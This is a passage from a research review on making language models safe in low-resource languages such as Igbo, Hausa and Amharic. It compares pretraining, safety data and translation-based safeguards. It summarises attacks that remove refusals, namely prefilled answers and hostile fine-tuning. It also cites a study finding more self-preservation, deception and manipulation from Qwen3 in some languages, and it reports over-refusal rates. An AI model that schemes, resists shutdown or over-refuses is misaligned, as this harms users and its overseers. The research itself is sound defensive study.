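AfriqueQwen had much more preparation, through continued pretraining in African languages. Oppong and colleagues included it in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* to see how a model arranges prompts before any safety training. They used principal component analysis to reduce each activation from thousands of numbers to a point on a two-dimensional plot. They chose the two axes that capture the most variation among harmful and harmless English prompts.

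On this plot, prompts in Hausa, Twi and Amharic mostly formed tight clusters by language. The harmful ones did not move to the region of harmful English prompts. AfriqueQwen showed the same pattern as the three models without the African pretraining, so the extra text apparently hadn't produced a representation of harm shared across the languages.

That is weak evidence about safety data. The plots use two axes chosen for English, so they can miss a difference between harmful and harmless Hausa prompts that lies in another direction. They also leave out the model that AfriqueQwen started from, so they can't show whether the extra text brought the languages closer together. Because AfriqueQwen had no safety training, the experiment can't show whether such training would have worked better after the extra text.

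The sample replies show more about what exposure to a language does without safety data. Native speakers judged that AfriqueQwen understood English well, Hausa and Swahili moderately, and Twi and Amharic poorly. When asked in English for ways to self-harm, it listed methods. When asked the same thing in Twi, it gave what looked like a Bible reference, perhaps picked up from religious web pages, and then repeated the prompt. The Twi reply looks harmless because the model didn't understand the request, and training on more Twi text could well lead it to list methods in Twi too.

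The Singlish experiment by Lim and colleagues supports this reading. Their model was already adapted to Southeast Asian languages, but it refused few unsafe prompts until they added safety data. The earlier adaptation may still have helped the safety data work.

### Released models with different pretraining

Neuwinger and colleagues tested released models on their template-based prompts, which gives a broader but less controlled comparison. Apertus was pretrained on text in very many languages, while Olmo was pretrained mostly on English. If pretraining on many languages were enough to make a model safe in them, Apertus should be much safer than Olmo on translated prompts.

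The table shows the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer, first for the original English prompts and then averaged across translations. The HarmBench prompts cover 60 languages and the WildGuard ones 44. Over-refusal is how often each model refused the harmless counterparts of the HarmBench prompts.

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated | Over-refusal |
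|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 10.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 5.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 25.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 4.6 |

Apertus 70B gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of translated HarmBench prompts, almost as many as Olmo's 13.7%, and it did worse than Olmo on WildGuard. Broad pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee safety in many languages. The English results support this, since Llama 3.3 gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the English HarmBench prompts, even though English must have been the most common language in its pretraining text.

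Exposure to a language might affect how well refusals carry over from English rather than how often a model refuses in English. The evidence for this is mixed. On HarmBench, Apertus 70B was only 4.5 points worse in translation than in English, while Olmo was 13.7 points worse. On WildGuard, Apertus 70B had the larger gap, at 11.0 points against 7.9 for Olmo.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of exposure, because the models also differ in size, safety training and much else. Qwen's excellent result might come from wide language coverage, better safety data or both. Apertus may also look less safe than Olmo in some languages because it writes them better, as Olmo's misleadingly low rate of unsafe answers in Amharic suggests.

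Comparisons within the Apertus family remove some of these differences. Version 1.5 of the 8B model gave far fewer unsafe answers in translation than the earlier version, but it refused a quarter of the harmless prompts. The cause of the change is unclear because the two versions may differ in pretraining and later training. The template-based safety training, however, removed most of the earlier 8B model's unsafe answers without any further pretraining, so much of that model's problem lay in its safety training, whatever its exposure to the languages had contributed.

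### Scheming and pretraining coverage

*LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) compares languages within one model, so size and architecture stay the same. The study used Petri, an automated auditing tool, to test Qwen3-30B-A3B in English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Vietnamese. A second model, the auditor, tried to provoke bad behaviour in scenarios lasting several turns, and a third, the judge, scored behaviours in each conversation from 1 to 10.

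The researchers' scheming score combines five of the behaviours: emotional manipulation, self-preservation, self-serving bias, deception and encouraging a user's delusions. It averaged 2.07 in English and Chinese and 2.77 in the other four languages, which is 34.2% higher.

Most of the languages that the researchers call "medium- to low-resource" are not low-resource by any usual standard. Spanish and Portuguese are in the high-resource group in the Llama 2 experiment, and the researchers judge that Qwen3 reasons well enough in all six languages. The study therefore provides little evidence about languages a model barely understands. Qwen's developers haven't published the share of each language in its pretraining text. The researchers inferred from technical reports on Qwen models that English and Chinese dominate, and they didn't try to rank the other four.

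Self-preservation accounts for much of the difference. Scores for it averaged 1.0, the minimum, in English, Chinese and Arabic, but 3.4 in Spanish and 4.4 in Vietnamese. Without it, the gap between the two groups falls from 34% to about 18%. Apart from rounding, the self-preservation scores are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each average covered only five conversations. It would also be odd for Arabic to do as well as English if pretraining coverage were the cause.

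The statistical test is less convincing than it looks because the scores within a language aren't independent. The researchers shuffled 30 scores, five for each language, and found that a gap this large would arise by chance 1.9% of the time. But a bad translation or a biased judge could raise all five of a language's scores. If the test treated each language as one unit, there would be only 15 ways to choose two languages from six. The probability then couldn't be below 1 in 15, or about 7%, even though English and Chinese had the two lowest averages.

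Languages with more pretraining text probably also get more safety training. If so, safety would correlate with the amount of pretraining text even if pretraining had no effect of its own.

### Safety data inside pretraining

Developers can also change what the pretraining text teaches about safety, instead of only adding more of it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite harmful passages with context and warnings, such as a parent explaining a photograph of a lynching to a child. They turned the worst material into conversations in which someone refuses a request, then rewrote those conversations as moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag throughout unsafe passages so the model could learn to predict when text was becoming harmful. While the model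 writes, a search procedure can use the tag to discard risky continuations.

Before any instruction tuning, a model with ordinary pretraining completed 44% of harmful prompts, and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. After both had ordinary safety training, the difference almost disappeared. It returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics problems. The next table shows how often attacks succeeded after that fine-tuning, as Maini and colleagues added each part of the method.

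| Pretraining text | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6 |
| The above and refusals | 25.1 |
| The above and moral lessons | 20.0 |
| The above and warning tags | About 8 |

Removing harmful text made the model slightly less safe than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues think the model had never learned how to respond to such material. When they used the warning tags only in later fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded, so the timing mattered as well as the content. The effect on helpfulness is less clear, because they mention a modest increase in over-refusal in their introduction but found none when they tested 300 harmless prompts.

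If fine-tuning on mathematics can undo a model's refusals, continued pretraining on a large amount of ordinary Igbo text might do the same. A developer who taught an existing chat assistant Igbo this way could make it better at the language but less safe in English. The damage might be different, though, because raw text, unlike mathematics problems, doesn't come with answers to imitate.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that making pretraining text safe is not enough, because models can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. To show this, they built an artificial world of drugs and health outcomes. A model could learn what each drug does but was supposed to refuse to say which drug would cause a given injury. Even after the researchers removed all statements that answered such questions from pretraining, attacks that supplied the start of an answer succeeded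 30.6% of the time. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes nearly stopped the attacks, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

The same could happen with a new language. A model that can already explain in English how to make a poison may be able to do so in Igbo after further training on only ordinary Igbo text.

Li and colleagues teach the model to check text for safety instead of removing unsafe text from the training data. They split pretraining documents into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small safety classifier adds a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each one. The text ends after an unsafe label, so the model learns to stop there. They add similar labels to the later fine-tuning data.

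They tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 100 billion tokens. With verdicts in both stages, the model caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% when they appeared only in later training. Precision fell from 97.8% to 94.9%, so a slightly larger share of its warnings were false alarms. Under hostile fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time, compared with over 75% for both an ordinary model and the one Maini and colleagues released.

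That protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Li and colleagues mixed a few of their own safety examples into the attacker's data and prompted the model to begin its response with a verdict. Without these two measures, attack success rose to 79.5%. This matters for low-resource languages because local developers often adapt open models.

Both sets of experiments used English web text and English safety benchmarks. They show that safety data in pretraining can make refusals harder to remove, but the usual problem in Igbo or Khmer is that models answer harmful requests even without an attack. In English, ordinary safety training already made models refuse nearly all such requests. Safety pretraining might help more in a language that later training neglects, because the model's behaviour there depends more on pretraining. For that to happen, the effect would have to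 carry over from English, or a developer would have to repeat the safety pretraining in that language.

Repeating this work in a low-resource language would be hard because it requires a classifier that recognises harm in the language, a model that can rewrite text in it, and enough text to work on. Maini and colleagues generated about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, far more than is available in most low-resource languages. A developer might have to translate the English material, which would bring back the problem of translation quality.

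### Varying exposure and safety data together

More pretraining text in a language doesn't seem to be enough to make a model safe in it. Llama 3.3 gave unsafe answers even in English, and Apertus gave them in many languages despite its broad pretraining. Some text in the language must be necessary, because a model that has seen no Igala can't reliably tell a harmful Igala request from a harmless one. But a model that has seen a little doesn't always need more before safety data helps. Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer unsafe answers in Amharic after the template-based training, even though it had scored poorly on an Amharic exam and received no additional pretraining.

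To measure how much exposure matters, researchers would need to vary exposure and the amount of safety data separately in the same model. The simplest version has four conditions, and the table shows what the strongest form of the bottleneck view predicts for each, using the same illustrative numbers as before. Extra text raises u from 0.3 to 0.9, and safety data adds 0.4 × u to r, which starts at 0.5.

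| Extra pretraining text | Added safety data | Refused (%) | Harmful answers (%) | Not understood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| No | Yes | 19 | 11 | 70 |
| Yes | No | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 77 | 13 | 10 |

Here the safety data adds far more refusals with the extra text than without it. Harmful answers are still slightly more common in the last row than in the second, because the model now understands far more of the requests.

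A larger gain in refusals wouldn't by itself prove that the model had learned more from each safety example. If safety data raised r by 0.4 in both cases, it would still add more refusals with the extra text, because the model would understand more of the test prompts. Measuring refusals only on prompts the model understood would separate the two explanations. Under the strong form of the view, safety data would raise refusals of those prompts by 12 points without the extra text and 36 with it. The increase would be 40 points in both cases if the effect on r were flat.

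None of the studies above covers all four conditions. ALMA and Llama 2 provide the second and fourth, with an unknown amount of extra text in the tested languages. AfriqueQwen provides only the third.

A full experiment would start with one base model and a language that it handles poorly, such as Hausa, but that has enough text online to vary the amount used in training. Researchers could train copies of the model on no extra Hausa text, 100 million tokens or a billion, and combine each amount with no safety examples, a few hundred or several thousand, for a total of nine models. A further set of models should get a billion tokens of new English text instead, to show how much of any change comes from longer training alone. Fluent speakers should write or check the safety examples so that researchers don't mistake the effects of bad translation for poor comprehension.

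The researchers should use matched harmless prompts and a comprehension test, and also test refusals in English before and after training on the extra Hausa text. Giving a finished chat assistant the same continued pretraining would show whether it removes refusals the model already had.

The computing cost would be modest. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a 7-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a day or two on a single modern data-centre chip. Writing and checking the Hausa examples would probably cost more.

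## Where a developer's effort should go

A developer who wants to make a particular model safe in Igbo needs to know how that model fails in Igbo. The possible remedies are more pretraining text, stronger safety training in high-resource languages, a small or large set of Igbo examples, and a safeguard outside the model. Aziz and colleagues recommend checking whether a model represents harm in a language before choosing a remedy. This is sensible advice, but the result of that check is hard to interpret without knowing how well the model understands the language.

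### Three tests, in order

The developer should first test comprehension on harmless text, using a reading test such as Belebele and a few hundred everyday requests that the model summarises in English. With harmless text, refusals are less likely to lower the score, and the model can't guess the answer from alarming words. The developer should also run the test in English, because a low score there would suggest that the test is badly designed. A third run should use a machine translation of the Igbo into English. If that raises the score a lot, the translator handles Igbo better than the model does, and a safeguard based on translation becomes more promising.

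The second test uses matched pairs of harmful and harmless Igbo prompts. The developer trains a simple classifier on the model's activations for some of the pairs and measures its AUC on the rest, at several layers. It's also worth training a classifier on English pairs and testing it on the same held-out Igbo pairs. If only the Igbo-trained classifier can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, the model probably encodes harmfulness differently in Igbo, and English safety data may transfer poorly.

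In the third test, the model answers the prompts in Igbo and English, and the developer records how often it refuses harmful prompts, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how good its replies are. Each prompt needs several attempts. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that in low-resource languages, models more often gave a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next.

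Their study also shows why the English results matter. They tested 61 configurations of commercial models on MultiJail prompts in ten languages, with ten attempts per prompt, and fitted the results with a model from educational testing:

chance of a safe response = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

Here θ is the model's overall safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, while γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole and τ is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The term α sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A low θ means the model needs better safety training in every language. A high τ is a reason to check the prompt's translation before blaming the model. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but native speakers traced some of the most extreme values to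 serious mistranslations.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. They included all 16 configurations of Grok, xAI's model, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference, since a check found incomprehension in 2.2% of Grok's responses. A model like this needs stronger safety training in English, and more Bengali text would do little for its safety.

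The figure of 22 overstates how common the pattern is, because many configurations are the same model with different sampling settings. MultiJail has no harmless prompts, so Grok may refuse more prompts in Bengali whether they are harmful or not.

### From test results to a remedy

The table shows which remedy each pattern of results favours. Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, and there are no agreed cut-offs for "poor" or "good".

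| Comprehension | Matched pairs inside the model | Behaviour | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Not separable | Mostly unusable replies, few genuine refusals | More pretraining text, followed by safety data |
| Good | Separable | Many harmful answers, in English as well | Stronger high-resource safety training |
| Fair or good | Separable | Many harmful answers, but few in English | Small target-language calibration set |
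| Fair or good | Separable | Many harmful answers even after calibration, or badly written refusals | Large target-language set |
| Good | Not separable | Similar treatment of harmful and harmless prompts | Large target-language set with closely matched harmless prompts |
| Any | Unknown, because the developer has no access to activations | Too many harmful answers for release | Outside safeguard |

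Qwen2.5-7B in Amharic belongs in the first row, because it did poorly on all three counts.

Llama 3.1 8B in Swahili looks more like the third row, although nobody has tested it on matched pairs. Aziz and colleagues found that it refused 38.6% of harmful prompts and 0.8% of harmless ones. Their repair, calibrated with 64 Swahili examples, raised those figures to 53.7% and 1.4%. The repaired model still failed to refuse nearly half of the harmful prompts, so the next step would be a large Swahili training set. Neuwinger and colleagues included such a set in their template-based training, which made Llama much safer in Swahili.

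Calibration is worth trying before collecting a large set of safety data because it needs few examples and adds little delay. One or two examples of each kind in the target language often improved the classifier that Aziz and colleagues used to detect harmful prompts, and the full repair slowed the models by 0.7% to 2.2%. The researchers caution that calibration doesn't replace multilingual safety training. It can't guarantee a well-worded refusal, cover every category of harm or withstand deliberate attacks.

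### Why the order of text and safety data matters

More text can make a model more dangerous if the developer adds nothing else. In the u × r model, a language model understands a share u of harmful prompts and refuses a share r of those, so it gives harmful answers to u × (1 − r) of all harmful prompts. If new Igbo text raises u from 0.3 to 0.6 while r stays at 0.5, harmful answers double from 15 to 30 per 100 harmful prompts.

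The extra text is still valuable, because the model would also understand ordinary questions more often. But it increases the need for safety data, which may work better once the model has seen the text. The next table is based on the strong version of the pretraining view, in which safety data raises r by 0.4 × u.

| Order | Harmful answers after the first step | Harmful answers after both | Refusals after both |
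|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data, then text | 11 | 23 | 37 |
| Text, then safety data | 30 | 16 | 44 |

Training the model on text in the language before adding safety data gives the better final model. But the model is most dangerous between the two steps, so the developer shouldn't release it then. The order affects the final numbers because how much safety data raises r depends on how much the model understands.

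Another reason to put safety training last is that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes an experiment in which fine-tuning a safety-trained model on new languages had this effect, even though the new data was harmless. A developer who adds Igbo to a finished assistant should therefore include English safety examples in the last stage and test English again afterwards.

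### Safeguards outside the model

A safeguard outside the assistant can work even when the assistant understands little Igbo, because another model processes the text. In a common design, a translation system translates the user's message or the assistant's reply into English, and an English classifier decides whether to block it.

Lemofouet and colleagues write that this approach beats multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. The study they cite, *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), supports a narrower claim. It compared ways of detecting toxic comments in 17 languages. The best translation-based system had a higher AUC than the best ready-made classifier in 13 of 16 languages, but it outperformed classifiers trained on the same kind of comments as the test in only three of seven.

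Four of the 13 wins, in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, mean very little because both approaches scored below 0.5, worse than guessing. In Malayalam, for example, translation won by 0.45 to 0.38. All four languages come from one dataset, so something may be wrong with its labels or with how the classifiers handle it. The other nine wins are in languages such as German, Turkish and Thai, each with more than 35 million documents in the FineWeb2 corpus.

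The main evidence for low-resource languages comes from Amharic, which has by far the least text of the 17 languages. Translation reached an AUC of 0.99 there, compared with 0.88 for a classifier trained on similar Amharic data. This is surprising because the translator, Llama 3.1 8B, did only slightly better than guessing on an Amharic exam.

Overall, Bell and colleagues found that translation helped more in languages with more text and better machine translation. The review's broader wording may come from another of their comparisons, in which Llama 3.1 8B classified the comments itself. Translating the comments first made it more accurate in six of seven lower-resource languages. Llama also refused to translate some toxic comments, which left the classifier without a usable translation. Fine-tuning Llama on translation data reduced these refusals in every language, but classification improved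 mainly in the higher-resource ones.

Requests for harmful help differ from toxic comments because they can be polite. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built X-Guard, a translation-based safeguard for text written by language models. They adapted a translation model to 132 languages and trained a 3-billion-parameter classifier to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. Accuracy was 97.2% in English and 70.4% across all 132 languages, and the researchers traced low scores in several languages to translation failures. Performance on real conversations could be worse, since Google's translation service produced both the translator's training data and the multilingual test.

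A safeguard with 70% accuracy would block many harmless messages from ordinary users. If 10 of every 1,000 Igbo messages were harmful and the safeguard were equally accurate on harmful and harmless ones, it would catch seven of the harmful messages and block 297 of the 990 harmless ones. At the accuracy measured in English, it would catch nearly all the harmful messages and block about 28 harmless ones.

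Lucas and colleagues accept that English filters can catch obvious violations, but object that translation loses local meanings, adds cost and delay, and gives attackers another target. The objection about lost meanings is strongest for slurs and euphemisms, since translation is more likely to preserve the meaning of a request for bomb-making instructions.

A safeguard can also read the original language directly. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, grouped 100 languages into clusters and trained a classifier on 13 high-resource languages chosen from them, so the other 87 needed no training data of their own. *AfriGuard* (2026) instead used data in African languages to train classifiers of only 270 million parameters. These were competitive with a 9-billion-parameter classifier from Google, though they still did better in English. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*,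 found that one model reached an F1 score of 98.56 out of 100 in English, but they warn that such English scores overstate protection in low-resource languages.

### What the remedies cost

Computing time for continued pretraining is affordable, but the text to train on may not exist. FineWeb2 has about 428 million documents in German and 280,355 in Amharic. Kamba has far less text than Amharic. A developer could pay people to digitise books or transcribe speech, but the speakers may want a say in how companies use the results. Lucas and colleagues recommend agreements on consent and shared benefits, and point to Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their language data.

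Producing safety data mainly requires fluent speakers' time. If writing or correcting an example takes five minutes, 64 examples take a little over five hours, 3,000 take 250 hours and 10,000 take more than 800. For many languages, the harder problem may be finding people who are fluent, available and willing to read harmful material all day.

Better filtering can reduce the amount of data needed. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes a 2025 study of Hindi by Rakesh Paul and co-authors, who used a large Llama model to translate preference data while leaving code, formulas and web links intact. After automatic quality checks, 40,000 examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. However, Hindi has much more text and better machine translation than Igbo, and a filter helps only if it can detect bad translations in the target language.

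Outside safeguards vary just as much, with one in the review using 386,000 training examples across nine languages and another using only 1,000. They also add a cost to every message. Tokenizers already make some non-Latin scripts up to 5.6 times as expensive to process, according to research that Lucas and colleagues cite. Translating each message adds to that expense because the message has to be processed again.

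### What each camp recommends

Lucas and colleagues propose building safety into pretraining with small collections of safety text, starting with about 20 widely used languages. This requires much less text than giving low-resource languages a proportional share of the general pretraining data, which makes the plan more affordable, but it doesn't fit well with their diagnosis. If a model learns little from Igbo safety examples because it has seen too little Igbo, moving a small set of examples into pretraining won't solve the problem.

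Their other main recommendation, that communities should help define harm, is useful whichever view is right. Speakers know the local slurs and euphemisms that an English dataset leaves out. They can also identify harmless topics that a model refuses to discuss.

Aziz and colleagues recommend a small repair in languages where the model already represents harm, and better representation learning where it doesn't, so the pretraining view could still be right for some languages. Researchers who emphasise data quality would prioritise natural text, coverage of local harms and well-matched harmless prompts.

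Lemofouet and colleagues call in their review for progress on pretraining, alignment methods and native-language tests all at once. That makes sense for the field, but a developer with a budget for one language has to choose what to do first. The three tests are a good first step, because they need only a few hundred prompts and could keep the developer from working for months on the wrong remedy.

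### Limiting service

If no remedy works well enough, the developer can limit what the model does in the language. Leaving Igbo off the list of supported languages protects nobody, because the model will still answer people who write in Igbo. Blocking Igbo altogether would stop attacks that translate harmful requests into it, but it would be a serious loss for its speakers.

Given the same 1,000 messages, 10 of them harmful, a model with u at 0.3 and r at 0.5 would give one or two harmful answers. If it also understood 30% of the harmless messages and answered those usefully, a complete block would deprive speakers of nearly 300 useful answers. Whether the block is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful answers could be. It would be a poor way to stop someone from writing a scam email, but it might be justified if the model could give serious help with a weapon capable of killing thousands.

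A narrower limit would block only the most dangerous topics in Igbo. This may be feasible even when a model understands the language poorly, since models seem to identify a prompt's topic more easily than its exact intent. Some harmless questions about explosives or poisons would go unanswered, but people could still ask about school, farming or a forgotten password.

Even refusals meant to protect people can do harm. Lucas and colleagues argue that false refusals push users towards less regulated services or into other languages, and that this switching leaves less data in the users' own languages. So a developer that blocks Igbo may make the language harder to support later.

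Speakers can't weigh these risks if they don't know how well a model works in their language. Lucas and colleagues note that developers don't routinely list the languages their models support, and Yong and colleagues found that few developers report multilingual safety training and testing. Lucas and colleagues want developers to publish attack success and false refusal rates for each language and state plainly where a model falls short. For example, developers could tell Igbo speakers that the model often misunderstands requests and that its safety training is weaker in Igbo than in English.
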